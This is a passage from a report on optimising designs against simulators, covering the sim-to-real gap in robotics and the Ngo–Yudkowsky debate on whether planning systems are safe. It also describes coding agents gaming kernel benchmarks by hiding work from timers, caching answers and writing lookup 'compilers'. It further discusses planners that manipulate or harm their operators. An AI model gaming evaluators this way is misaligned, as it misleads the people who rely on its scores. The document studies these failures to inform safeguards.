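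Later that year, Sakana's researchers published a more careful study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new search on 200 tasks from a standard test set and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they removed tasks with known flaws. These flaws were different from the memory exploit. In one task, for example, the trusted program did so much unnecessary work that a sensible kernel could run 51 times faster. The search still found real improvements, but the flawed tasks had more than doubled the average speed-up.

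Later kernel searches have exposed more faults of this kind. Agents in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) hid work from the timer or postponed it until the correctness check. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), reported speed-ups sometimes exceeded 1,000-fold because a kernel calculated its answer once, stored it and returned the stored copy on every later run. The paper attributes this to the agents' access to the whole codebase. Ha and Schmidhuber gave their controller a similar advantage, but a language model can also read the evaluator's code and work out its weaknesses.

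More searching can make the problem worse, as the calculation for heavy-tailed errors predicts. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compared the scores that coding agents could see with their results on more realistic, hidden tests. In 73.8% of its kernel optimisations, the visible score improved but the hidden result did not. Across the study, the proportion of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Asking the agents to criticise their own work reduced the proportion by 17 to 19 percentage points in some kernel experiments, but had no consistent effect on a second set of tasks and sometimes increased it.

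*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 30 larger programming projects. Agents could see tests of single features, such as selecting or grouping records in a database, while hidden tests combined those features. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests, but hidden scores were often much lower. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad, because an agent that builds each feature separately and fails to make them work together may only be a poor programmer. In either case, the visible score overstates the program's quality, and further search did not reliably close the gap.

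The trend isn't uniform. Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), successive versions of an agent that rewrote itself exploited kernel tests less often, even though nobody had selected them on kernel tasks. The researchers could not tell which changes were responsible, so engineers have little to copy from the result.

Engineers can repair particular faults. SOL-ExecBench's evaluator now uses random inputs and clears stored results before each timing. The safeguards in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) reject kernels that tamper with the timing code and stop kernels from reading answers that the trusted program has left in memory. The researchers also instruct their agents not to cheat, but they don't rely on those instructions for enforcement. Relying on the safeguards instead seems right, because a locked file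 protects against every candidate, including one whose author never read the instructions.

### Caution built into the score

For wrong predictions, the simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

cautious score = U(S(a)) − λ × σ(a)

Here σ(a) is an estimate of the simulator's error for candidate a, and λ sets how much that error counts. With λ = 1, candidate A's score in the earlier example drops from 10 to 1 and candidate B's from 6 to 5, so B now scores higher.

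The penalty depends on an accurate estimate of σ. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to estimate it for a robot simulator. The simulator predicts short videos of movements that a robot has already made, and the network learns to recognise unreliable predictions by comparing them with the real recordings. *HaWMPO* then uses the network's estimates to adjust the reward during training. But the network can be wrong too, and the search now favours candidates that the simulator overrates and the network fails to flag.

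An ensemble estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several models. Engineers train the models on the same data from different random starting points, then either penalise candidates on which they disagree or use only the lowest prediction for each candidate. If each of five models independently overrated one candidate in a thousand, all five would overrate only about one in 10¹⁵. In practice their errors are far from independent, because models trained on the same data have the same gaps. Five antenna simulators that all assumed an infinite metal sheet would have made the same error, so comparing their predictions would not have revealed it.

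A conservative model has caution built into its predictions. During training, engineers run a trial search on the model, then adjust it to give lower values to the designs the search reaches and higher values to designs in the records. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes the result as a lower bound on quality, meant to curb over-optimism about unfamiliar designs. A cruder method is to forbid unfamiliar designs outright. In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025), engineers rejected any wing that lay too far from its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data, then checked their choices with 60 runs outside the model.

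All these methods give up some good designs to avoid bad ones, because a better wing may be unusual. Pessimism alone doesn't help, since subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the winner unchanged. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested this on robot simulators that predicted success too often. Labelling all the altered recordings as failures, including 580 successes, made the simulator less optimistic but also much worse at distinguishing good actions from bad ones. The paper's own method separated the two better, with a difference in predicted value of 0.282 against 0.103, but using its predictions to choose the best of several actions brought no clear benefit.

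*StressDream* (2026) steers a video simulator towards plausible bad outcomes and trains robots on them. These robots succeeded more often on every task tested than robots trained on ordinary predictions. But the search for bad outcomes is also a search against a model, and it sometimes raised its own measure of badness without meaningfully changing the video. It also cannot find a danger that the simulator never generates.

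### A second simulator held back

Another remedy is to test the search's winner on a second simulator that the search never used. The antenna team did this when it re-examined a design for another satellite with a more accurate program. The search cannot have selected for the second simulator's errors, so the second score is right on average as long as the two simulators' errors are unrelated.

This advantage shrinks with repeated use. Suppose the first winner fails the check, the engineers change the search and try again, and after 20 attempts they keep the design with the best score on the second simulator. They are now searching against the second simulator too, with 20 candidates. If the 20 designs are equally good and the second simulator's errors have standard deviation r, the chosen design's second score is too high by about 1.9r on average. This happens even if the search program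 never has access to the second simulator, because the engineers use its scores to decide when to try again and which design to keep.

Charles Ofria met an extreme version of this while studying digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and compete for space. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Each time one mutated, he tested it in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate in the main population rose anyway, because the organisms adapted to the test that decided which of them survived. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then used inputs like those in the main environment, but some organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, which gave them a chance of passing.

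Engineers can slow this down by checking few designs, counting their checks, and replacing the test once it has influenced too many decisions. PlayWorld suggests ending training when results on real robots stop improving. Real trials are free of simulation errors, but the results of a limited number of trials depend partly on luck, and choosing the best of many stopping points favours lucky results.

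### What an exploited error does to the artefact

When a search exploits an error in the simulator, the result usually fails outside it. The controller from the game without fireballs survived no longer than random play, and nobody could have put Punch's carbon atoms in the same place. Each search had steered only towards a high score, so it had little reach in the world.

When a language model proposes the candidates and one can get full marks by exploiting the evaluator, the score no longer depends on what else that candidate does. The evaluator therefore filters out none of the biases that the model brings from its training or instructions.

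Reduced reach doesn't protect the people who use the artefact. Suppose a simulator estimates beam strength with errors that have a standard deviation of 5% of the load. An engineer designs one beam by hand, and the simulator puts its strength at 115% of the load. The real beam is too weak only if the simulator has overestimated its strength by more than three standard deviations, which happens about once in 740 cases. A search then compares a million beams of equal real strength and returns the one with the highest simulated strength, also 115%. That estimate is too high by about 24% of the load on average, so the real strength is about 91% of the load and the beam breaks. The equal strengths make this a worst case, but it shows that a safety margin that is ample for a hand-designed beam can be too small for one found by search, even when both have the same simulated strength.

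A load test would expose the weak beam before anyone stood on it. The fault in Feldt's brake controller would have been obvious on its first landing, but a pilot might have been in the aircraft by then. Other exploited errors are harder to notice, such as a kernel that returns a stored answer. Its output is correct only while the input stays the same, so it can pass a demonstration and then give wrong results in use without any sign that it has stopped calculating.

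## Do designs optimised in simulation work in the world?

Premise 4 of the safety argument is that the artefact does in the world roughly what it did in the simulator. This premise fails badly when a search exploits a bug, such as the one that gave Sims's swimming creatures free energy. Even a simulator with no bugs simplifies the world, so people have to build its winning designs to find out whether they work. Roboticists have done this more often than most, and their results range from batches in which every design failed to batches in which nearly all worked.

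### A robot that walked three times as far in simulation

*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) studied a small four-legged robot with eight motors. Each motor swung back and forth once a second, and two numbers between 0 and 1 determined the gait. One set the angle around which the legs swung, and the other set the size of the swing. A gait's score was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. The researchers ran an evolutionary search ten times in a physics simulator and loaded each winning gait into the real robot. With these gaits, the robot walked an average of 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm in reality.

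Because only two numbers varied, the team could also map the distances covered across the whole set of candidates, using 5,500 gaits run on the real robot and 5,500 run in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, but the real one had only one important peak. A search that climbed the simulated peak in the top left corner would have returned a gait that performed very badly on the real robot. But the maps agreed in one region, where many gaits covered more than 900 mm in simulation and in reality, about as far as gaits that people had tuned by hand.

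The researchers mostly blamed the simulator's treatment of slipping feet. They also found that fast gaits, in which the robot is often off balance, were harder to simulate than steady ones, because an unstable robot magnifies small errors.

### Where the gap comes from

*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a review by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), uses "reality gap" for the differences between the simulated and real environments. It uses "performance gap" for the resulting difference in a robot's results, which is what this report means by "reality gap". A design can transfer well from an inaccurate simulator if the inaccuracies don't affect what it does. For example, a robot without a camera is unaffected by a simulator that gets every colour wrong.

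Many gaps between simulation and reality come from physics that the simulator leaves out. Most robot simulators treat parts as perfectly rigid and motors as delivering the requested force instantly, but real parts bend and real motors lag. Simulators also rarely include the battery. Its voltage drops under load, so a real motor is weakest just when the robot tries to accelerate.

Wrong parameters are another cause. A simulator may have the correct equation for friction but the wrong value for a particular floor, and the right value may change as parts wear. In *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (2018), Nygaard, Martin and colleagues measured the effect of such a change by lowering a walking robot's supply voltage from 14.8 to 12 volts. This reduced the speed and strength of its joints by about 20%, and gaits that had evolved at the higher voltage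 became 38% slower.

Manufacturing also adds errors, because real parts differ slightly from the drawing and real gears have some play. Sensors add more, because many simulators give each reading an independent random error of fixed size, whereas a real depth camera's errors grow with distance and cluster at the edges of objects.

The size of the gap between simulation and reality also depends on the robot, so a simulator that works well for one may work badly for another. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) tested one controller on seven types of humanoid robot, each commanded to walk at 0.6 metres per second for ten seconds. All seven followed the command less accurately than in simulation, but the relative gap varied greatly, even between robots of similar size.

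### Adding noise to the simulator

One early remedy was to make the simulator less precise on purpose. In the 1990s, roboticists added random errors to simulated sensors so that a search could not rely on their exact values. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007), an overview of the field, recounts that in one early experiment too much noise was preferable to too little, because noise encouraged more general solutions. Nick Jakobi and colleagues then showed that extreme noise could also do harm, since a search may find controllers that depend on it.

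Jakobi turned this into a method called minimal simulation. The designer models the features that the task requires, and the simulator varies the irrelevant ones so much that no controller can benefit from relying on them. For example, a robot that follows corridors has to detect walls, but the brightness of the walls should not matter. If the simulator picks a new brightness for every trial, a controller that works at only one brightness gets a poor score.

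The method worked on a six-legged robot, but Mouret and colleagues point out that Jakobi gave no general procedure for choosing what to vary and by how much. It is hard to know where to add noise, particularly for walking robots. Identifying every badly modelled effect would already solve much of the problem.

Domain randomisation applies a similar idea to physical parameters. In each simulated trial, the program draws new values for quantities such as mass, friction and motor delay. The search then keeps the candidate with the best average score:

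a∗ = argmax over a ∈ A of the average over θ of U(S_θ(a))

Suppose a legged robot can use a fast gait, which covers 12 m on a floor with good grip but makes it fall immediately on a slippery one, or a slow gait, which covers 7 m on either. A search that simulates only the floor with good grip picks the fast gait, but one that simulates each floor half the time picks the slow gait, because it averages 7 m and the fast gait averages 6 m. The slow gait is a sensible choice if the real floor may be slippery, but on a floor with good grip it covers 5 m less than the fast one. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) reports this effect in legged robots, where a method trained over a wide range of parameters tended to produce cautious behaviour.

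Aljalbout and colleagues credit randomisation with several of the field's older milestones, including robot hands that manipulate objects and a drone that raced at champion level. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) shows a limit of the technique. Using controllers trained with ordinary randomisation, a real humanoid walked successfully across uneven and slippery laboratory floors. The researchers then altered the robot to widen the gap between simulation and hardware, for instance by fitting different feet that each added 3 kg, and it fell on rough ground with every controller trained that way. Randomising friction or mass cannot reproduce an effect the simulator does not model. The study's own method instead disturbs the forces at the simulated joints, which can stand in for many missing effects at once.

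### Learning where the simulator is right

The two maps of the quadruped suggested another method to Mouret and colleagues. If the simulator is accurate for some gaits and not for others, a search can learn which ones to trust and stay among them. They call this the transferability approach, and it gives each candidate two scores:

1. the distance the robot covers in simulation;
2. an estimate of how closely the real robot would follow its simulated path.

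The second score comes from a few real trials. The search kept 40 gaits at a time and ran for 200 generations. Every 20 generations, the team took the gait that differed most from the others, ran it on the real robot and recorded how far its path departed from the simulated one. The program estimated the departure for an untested gait by averaging the recorded departures, giving more weight to gaits that resembled it in distance covered, average body height and final heading. After the search, the team set a minimum second score and, from the gaits that met it, chose the one that covered the most distance in simulation.

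The method used about ten real trials to guide roughly 8,000 simulated ones. Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting when the simulator will be wrong is easier than learning the robot's performance directly. A program that predicts how far any gait will go has to learn much of the physics of walking from a handful of trials, while one that predicts the simulator's errors may need only a simple rule, such as distrusting any gait in which the simulated robot jumps unrealistically high.

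The experiment compared the transferability approach with several other methods, including a search that used 20 trials on the real robot and no simulator, and a simulated search followed by ten steps of adjustment on the real robot. The transferability approach produced the gaits that covered the most distance in reality, and their real and simulated distances were very similar. But it missed the best possible gait on each map, which covered about 1,500 mm. The problem was also easy, with two numbers to choose and many good solutions.

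Nygaard and colleagues object that such a method limits the results to what the simulator models well, which may draw the search towards simple, slow behaviour. The review *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* by Howison, Hauser and colleagues (2020) likewise concludes that the model's accuracy still limits the designs. The objection is fair, but most of the gaits the method excludes are ones that the simulated search could not have used anyway, because it could select them only for their simulated performance, which was wrong.

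### Tuning the simulator on real data

The most direct remedy is to correct the simulator. Collins, Brown and colleagues (*Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning*, 2020) recorded a real robot arm doing ten simple tasks, such as pushing a block or rolling a cylinder. They then used an evolutionary search to adjust the settings of five physics simulators and bring the simulated movements closer to the recordings. Depending on the task, the most accurate tuned simulator had 14% to 91% less error than the most accurate untuned one.

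A program's accuracy with default settings was a poor guide to its accuracy after tuning. On two tasks with rolling objects, one program had an error of about 500 with its defaults, while the other four had errors below 1. After tuning, that program was the most accurate of the five on both tasks. Tuning more settings did not reliably help. When Collins and colleagues increased the number of adjustable settings from 31 to 57, the lowest error fell on three tests and rose on five, probably because the larger search was harder to complete. The settings for friction and maximum joint speed had a particularly large effect.

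These errors come from the recordings used for tuning, so they don't show how well the tuned programs would predict a new task. That matters for a design search, which looks for candidates unlike those people have already tested. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, for example, a neural network trained to imitate a robot's dynamics predicted stable walking for a controller that failed catastrophically in the reference simulator.

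### A simulator for robots that nobody has built

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested tuning on new designs at a larger scale. Four AI coding agents, built on recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, designed small robots from construction-kit parts, motors and sometimes a 3D-printed part, and wrote a fixed program of motor commands for each robot. The robots had to cross obstacles such as a wall, a narrow bridge and a rope, each at three levels of difficulty. The researchers built all 135 designs that passed one of these tasks in simulation and ran them on a real course.

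The first simulator used public data about the parts. Fifteen designs passed in it, but none crossed its real course in 44 total tries. Tyres slipped, frames sagged, joints pulled apart and gears disengaged.

One of the agents then rebuilt the simulator. At its request, the researchers measured the parts on a workbench. One measurement showed that a type of pin resisted turning with less than a fifth of the assumed strength. The agent also compared videos of the failed robots with their simulations and added effects that the first version had left out, such as joints that come apart under load and a battery that weakens. It judged each change itself and kept only those that also held for videos it had not used for fitting.

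With the new simulator, 66% of the designs that passed in simulation also crossed the real course within three tries. The share was 77% on the easiest obstacles and 42% on the hardest, probably because hard obstacles leave less margin for error, so a design is more likely to fail if the simulator is slightly wrong.

The researchers also gave each agent the videos of its failures on the two easier levels and asked it to redesign the robot. This reduced the failures from 18 to 5 and raised the success rate from 73% to 93%. The 93% measures recovery on a course where the agent had already watched its robot fail, not success with a new design. The agents could also correct their copies of the simulator at this stage, but Nehme and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the redesigns.

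The results support premise 4 only for simulators that people have checked against the kind of thing the search is designing. They also show how much a few real tests can add. The agents simulated 12,774 different robots, about 95 for each one built. *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement* (2025), which proposes automated design of humanoid robots, likewise warns that greater simulator fidelity cannot by itself guarantee that a robot body will behave correctly, and that shortlisted designs still need hardware tests.

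### Does the best simulated design win in reality?

A simulator can be useful even if every number it predicts is wrong, as long as it ranks the candidate designs correctly. Predictions that are roughly right can still put the wrong design first. *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity*, an aerodynamic study by Rosser, Kok and colleagues (2019), provides unusually detailed evidence on this.

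The researchers simulated each wing as a row of flat blades connected by elastic joints. They used an evolutionary search to find wings that produced high lift with little power and torque. They then built 13 of the evolved wings and three hand-designed ones from carbon rods, steel wire and thin plastic film, and flapped each wing five times a second on a rig that measured its lift.

They measured complexity as the average of a wing's number of blades and its length, each as a fraction of the largest value. The gap did not grow steadily with complexity, although they had expected every additional blade to add its own errors. Several wings of medium complexity produced more lift than the simulator had predicted, while the longest ones, with complexity above about 0.7, produced far less.

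| Wing | Length (mm) | Predicted lift (g) | Measured lift (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-designed wing | 250 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| Evolved wing C | 308 | 2.9 | 10.1 |
| Evolved wing G | 393 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Evolved wing J | 454 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
| Evolved wing M | 526 | 13.9 | 4.4 |

Rosser and colleagues think the extra lift came from wake capture, in which a wing gains force from air that its previous stroke disturbed. They had left this effect out of the simulator and did not test the explanation. They describe the gap as small up to a complexity of about 0.6, but wing C, with a complexity of 0.54, produced 3.5 times the predicted lift.

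Wing C performed best of all the wings in reality but had the lowest predicted lift of the 13 evolved wings. Aljalbout and colleagues describe measuring this kind of mismatch with the correlation between simulated and real performance, which is 1 when real results rise exactly in line with simulated ones and around 0 when simulated results don't help predict real ones. For the 13 evolved wings, the correlation between predicted and measured lift is about −0.6, so wings with higher predicted lift tended to produce less. The team chose these wings to cover a range of sizes, so the figure may not hold for all possible wings. Even so, an engineer who built only the wing with the highest predicted lift would have got less than half the lift of wing C.

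Three evolved wings beat the best hand-designed one. Rosser and colleagues take this as evidence that their fast, rough simulator can guide a search towards good designs. But they found the best wing by building and measuring 13 wings, and the simulator's lift predictions would not have identified it.

The ranking held up better in a study of soft robots. In *Soft Robots Learn to Crawl*, Schaff, Sedal and Walter (2022) searched for a crawling robot made of a disk with inflatable legs. The search could put legs in any of eight positions and connect each to one of three air supplies, which gave 6,972 distinct designs with three to six legs. It also learned when to inflate the legs. Before the search, the team inflated one real leg, measured how it bent and corrected the simulated pressures to match. They say this greatly improved transfer to the real robot.

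Researchers built the top five designs and compared them with a robot based on an expert design. Four of the five crawled further than the expert's robot, and the fifth did about as well. The best design in simulation was also the best in reality, covering 2.3 times the expert robot's distance. Two of the five closely matched their simulated distances. The other three fell clearly short, mainly because their front legs gripped the real floor less firmly than the simulated one and slid backwards at each step. The expert's robot, which relies on small differences in friction, did better in reality than in simulation. The simulation therefore exaggerated the new designs' advantage, though a large advantage remained in reality.

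Recent results with humanoid robots are mixed in the same way. In *HuGo* (2026), language models wrote control programs for a humanoid, and the researchers tested the three programs with the best simulated results for each of two tasks on the real robot. The most successful program succeeded in 93.3% of 15 real trials on one task and 66.7% of 15 on the other. Both rates were close to those in simulation, but some of the other programs transferred less well. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a controller trained on real data succeeded in 31% of simulated attempts and 40% of real ones, while a controller trained on simulated data succeeded in 39% of simulated attempts and 35% of real ones. The simulated rates differed from the real ones by only 9 and 4 percentage points, but they ranked the two controllers in the wrong order. The real rates are close enough that chance might explain the reversal, but a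 search often has to choose between candidates this close together.

### How fidelity extends reach

A search steers the world only to the extent that choosing a better simulated result leads to a better real one. Suppose that simulated and real results both follow bell curves across the candidates, and that the correlation between them is ρ. If the winner's simulated result is k standard deviations above the average, then its expected real result is

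ρ × k

standard deviations above the average. The best of a thousand candidates has a k of about 3.2. With a correlation of 0.3, its real result will be about 1 standard deviation above average, and with a correlation of 0.9 it will be about 2.9. Searching a million candidates instead of a thousand raises k only to about 4.9, so with a correlation of 0.3 the real result would still be only about 1.5 standard deviations above average. In this example, the better simulator extends the search's reach much further than a thousand times more computing does.

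The simulator does not need to be equally accurate everywhere. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work in which a model that was accurate mainly near high-scoring behaviour led to better control than one trained to be equally accurate throughout. That suits a design search, which chooses its final design from those that score highly.

All the methods for closing the gap extend an optimiser's reach. Tuning makes the scores more accurate. Randomisation and the transferability approach leave many errors in place but steer the search towards candidates for which those errors matter less. In both cases, the real result improves even if the winner's simulated score falls. RoboBuilder's agent widened the simulator's scope by adding joints that come apart, so later searches could select robots that hold together. None of these methods extends a search's reach to anything the simulator still leaves out.

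Closing the reality gap can also weaken premise 1, that the search affects nothing outside its computer. The transferability approach runs a real robot about ten times before the search ends. Nygaard and colleagues evolved gaits and leg lengths entirely on a real robot, with 192 trials per experiment. This avoids the reality gap by giving up the simulator, but a bad candidate can then make a real robot fall over. Randomisation can avoid real trials during the search, although engineers may still need measurements to choose sensible ranges.

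### Is a poor simulator a safeguard?

A poor simulator makes a search safer in one kind of case, when the goal is harmful, because inaccuracy makes any goal harder to reach. Suppose a burglar uses a search to design a tool that opens locks. If the simulator gets the inside of a lock wrong, the tool will probably fail.

Optimising against a simulator limits what a search can aim at, but not what the resulting design can do, so it is not a general safeguard. Consider a controller for a factory arm that swings a 20 kg load. The motors and the load determine how hard the arm can hit someone, however good or bad the simulator was. A bad simulator only makes it harder to predict where the arm will go. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a controller that fails to transfer can be dangerous to the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby.

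Errors in a simulator can make a robot's effects in the world less predictable without making them small. *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that learned a backflip in a simplified simulator, which left out how extended legs slow a body's rotation. The real robot still jumped, but it turned too slowly and landed on its back. After further training to correct this, it completed nine flips out of ten. In the quadruped study, the ten winning gaits covered less distance on average in reality than in simulation, but the standard deviation of those distances was almost eight times as large, at 425 mm rather than 55 mm.

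An error can also make an artefact more powerful than predicted. Wing C produced 10.1 g of lift instead of the predicted 2.9 g. That hardly matters for a wing that weighs about a gram, but the same relative error in a large machine could break supports designed for the predicted force.

A search against a poor simulator selects as strongly as a search against an accurate one, but it favours whatever the simulator overrates, so the resulting design is not random or feeble. Mouret and colleagues note that the best simulated gaits are often highly dynamic and rely on unrealistic effects. An error that rewards violent movement will therefore tend to produce a robot that moves violently.

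Many failures are harmless for reasons unrelated to the simulator's quality. Most of the RoboBuilder robots that failed on the easier courses got stuck, fell off or tipped over. They did little damage because they were small machines on a test course, with people watching and filming them.

Making the simulator worse would also remove one of the main ways to find danger before anyone builds a design. Engineers can use the same program that scores designs to check them for collisions, overloads and falls. If it predicts the arm's path badly, they will also miss a path that crosses a walkway.

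A poor simulator is also unlikely to stay poor. People who run a design search want a product that works, so every failed prototype gives them a reason to improve the simulator and data to do it with. In RoboBuilder, an AI agent did much of the work of improving the simulator, and the share of simulated passes that were also passes on the real course rose from zero to about two thirds.

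## Is an output safer because it is only a design or a plan?

A search with an accurate simulator can steer towards real outcomes, so weakness can't be what makes it safe. Many people think the form of its output makes it safe, because a design or plan does nothing until somebody acts on it. In their September 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether this makes the output any safer when the planner is much better at planning than any person.

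### A planner that only writes things down

Ngo proposed a system that works out excellent plans but "just writes them down for humans to look at". Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose which plans to show, and why it should matter that its output reached the world through people. Suppose an AI far more capable than people designs microscopic machines that a laboratory can make from DNA. Yudkowsky saw no obvious difference in safety between the AI sending the DNA sequence straight to the laboratory and a person reading the sequence and retyping it into an email.

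His reasoning is spread over several exchanges and depends on these claims:

- A plan for a hard task is a path through time, which leads from the present state of the world to a particular outcome.
- A search for such plans keeps those that would bring about the outcome and discards the rest.
- Which plans would bring it about is a fact about the world, whatever kind of program does the searching.
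- For many ambitious outcomes, some of the plans that work best would harm people.
- A plan that works has much the same effects whoever carries it out.

If all five are true, a written plan is about as dangerous as the corresponding action. To separate the danger from a scheming mind, Yudkowsky imagined a malfunctioning time machine that has no thoughts or wishes and outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips. If machines that killed the programmers would lead to more paperclips, the time machine might output instructions for building them.

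The DNA example is convincing because the person in it only types the sequence. She can't tell what it will build, so her involvement protects nobody. An engineer given a drawing of a bicycle frame can judge it and refuse to build it. So the claim that it doesn't matter who carries out a plan is true of outputs that nobody understands, and less true the better people can judge them.

### Plans for situations that do not exist

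Ngo expected a different objection, that a system trained on people's ratings of its plans would learn to write plans that get high ratings. Yudkowsky agreed that choosing plans for their effect on the person who clicks "approve" already steers the world. But he thought the problem would remain even if the system gave people exactly what they asked for, because its plans would still lead to particular outcomes when people followed them. He thought a planning system without this property was impossible, like water that isn't wet.

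Ngo then described a planner that takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan for getting from one to the other. People give it a situation they are not in. Its plan would achieve the goal for somebody in that situation, but the system is not trying to achieve anything in the situation it is really in. Ngo later said that such a system does consequentialist reasoning, meaning that it chooses steps for their results, without itself being a consequentialist.

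Yudkowsky accepted that building such a planner was a coherent goal, and that it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He worried that training a system on imaginary situations might not make it indifferent to the real one, just as natural selection for spreading genes did not produce animals whose explicit aim is to spread genes. He also worried that a plan that would kill its readers or corrupt their thinking in the imaginary situation might do the same to its actual readers. Finally, somebody could give the planner the real world as its imaginary situation, which would make it dangerous without any change to its internal workings.

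Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, pointed out that some readers would still see a difference between a planner, which describes plans, and an agent, which executes them. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that a single line of code could remove the difference. Karnofsky had made the same observation about software and found it reassuring, since programmers can leave that line out. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether to trust everyone who has a copy of the planner to do so.

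Optimising against a simulator is a form of planning for an imaginary situation, but Yudkowsky's worries about such planning do not all apply to it equally. Nobody can enter the real world as the situation in the ST5 antenna program, because its inputs cannot describe a laboratory, a government or a person. An engineer could change little more than the size of the metal sheet and the frequencies. The worry that someone might enter the real world is serious for a general planner, because it accepts a description of anything.

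### Aiming at the problem or at the reader

Ngo then replied that planning has two parts, solving the problem and manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. He did not think the two differed in kind, but he thought training might still produce a system that spent 99% of its time on the first and 1% on the second, much as people have evolved to treat moving about and thinking as separate activities. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing microscopic machines would kill its operators if it spent even 1% of its time on how to do so, and that for them to survive, the share would have to be too small for the system to finish the thought.

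Ngo also asked how much extra reward such a system would get from learning to model people, compared with getting better at engineering. If it would get very little, training would do little to make it a manipulator. Yudkowsky replied that abilities can arise without being directly rewarded. Our ancestors gained an advantage from making stone tools and outwitting each other, and the resulting intelligence could later design nuclear power stations.

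If the simulator in a design search contains no readers, the answer to Ngo's question is exactly zero for the formula that scores candidates. Yudkowsky's reply therefore applies to a language model that proposes the candidates, but not to the formula.

In notes written after the conversation, Soares restated Yudkowsky's position as a claim about plans rather than minds. He imagined a plan for founding a start-up that would make its owner rich almost every time somebody followed it. To succeed so reliably, the plan would need ways to recover when something went wrong, such as instructions for finding and exploiting competitors' psychological weak points. Such a plan would be frightening whoever or whatever wrote it. A plan without such instructions would be much less frightening, but it would usually fail.

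This is a good argument about plans that have to succeed against opposition. It has much less force for an antenna, because an antenna doesn't have to overcome anyone's resistance to work.

### Why chess programs stay on the board

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* continues the dispute by paraphrasing a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He argues that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring power and resources, because these help with almost any goal. Most ways of acquiring them would also harm people, because human values are complicated and a plan has to fit them in many details at once. The list contains no agent, so the difficulty of finding a good plan on it doesn't depend on who searches.

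Ngo responded by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a grandmaster at chess, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it clearly fails for chess, and Ngo was willing to concede that it works for taking over the galaxy. Its structure alone therefore cannot show whether it works for curing cancer. He added that programs much less like agents than people are can beat them at chess because people are badly adapted to abstract thought, and the same might be true of medicine.

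One commenter proposed that a task is safer the easier it is and the more isolated it is from the real world. By this standard, a safe system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard but isolated, whereas founding a large company is hard and closely tied to the world. Another commenter argued that chess programs are safe because programmers can specify every possible move. A person asked to win at chess, the commenter added, would buy a copy of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, rather than learn the game. A powerful general AI might likewise look for ways to win that nobody had listed.

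Specifying the domain explains Ngo's list better than difficulty does, since beating a grandmaster is very hard by human standards. But the specification doesn't have to be complete. The antenna simulator wrongly assumed an infinite metal sheet, but this error did not let the search aim at anything outside radio engineering. A search cannot aim at people if the simulator and the score leave out both people and anything that could stand in for them.

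### When the simulator starts to include people

Suppose one antenna shape in a million would lead engineers to trust the design program too much and skip their tests. If this effect is unrelated to simulated radiation, the shape the program selects has a one-in-a-million chance of having it, the same as a shape drawn at random. Yudkowsky's argument assumes a search that compares paths through the real world, and this simulator contains no such paths.

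The argument gets stronger as the simulator represents more of the world. Suppose a company uses a search to design a painkiller. Its first simulator calculates only how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, so the search can select only for tight binding. A second simulator adds the patient's body, so the search can also select for longer relief. A third adds the behaviour of patients and doctors, which lets the company predict how many courses of the drug people will buy.

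Suppose the third simulator predicts that, out of 100 patients, molecule A will relieve the pain of 80 and molecule B will relieve the pain of 70. It also predicts that every patient will buy one course of whichever molecule is sold, but that B is mildly addictive, so 35 patients will each buy four more courses of it. If the score is the number of patients relieved, the search selects A, by 80 to 70. If the score is the number of courses sold, it selects B, by 240 to 100, because of a chain of future events that includes other people's cravings, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts.

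With the first simulator, the company could not have made this mistake however greedily it chose the score, because nothing in the simulator corresponded to addiction. With the third, whether it makes the mistake depends on the score. A more careful company could use the same simulator and subtract points for predicted addiction, so wider scope makes it possible to aim either at harm or away from it.

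Yudkowsky allowed that a narrow search might be safe. His example was AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He said that if designing microscopic machines posed no new kinds of challenge beyond those of protein folding, people might safely do it with a successor just as safe as AlphaFold 2, but he doubted the tasks were that similar. Asked whether a system could be good only at such engineering, without being superhuman at manipulating people, he answered "Perhaps, but not by default".

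### Harm from what the simulator leaves out

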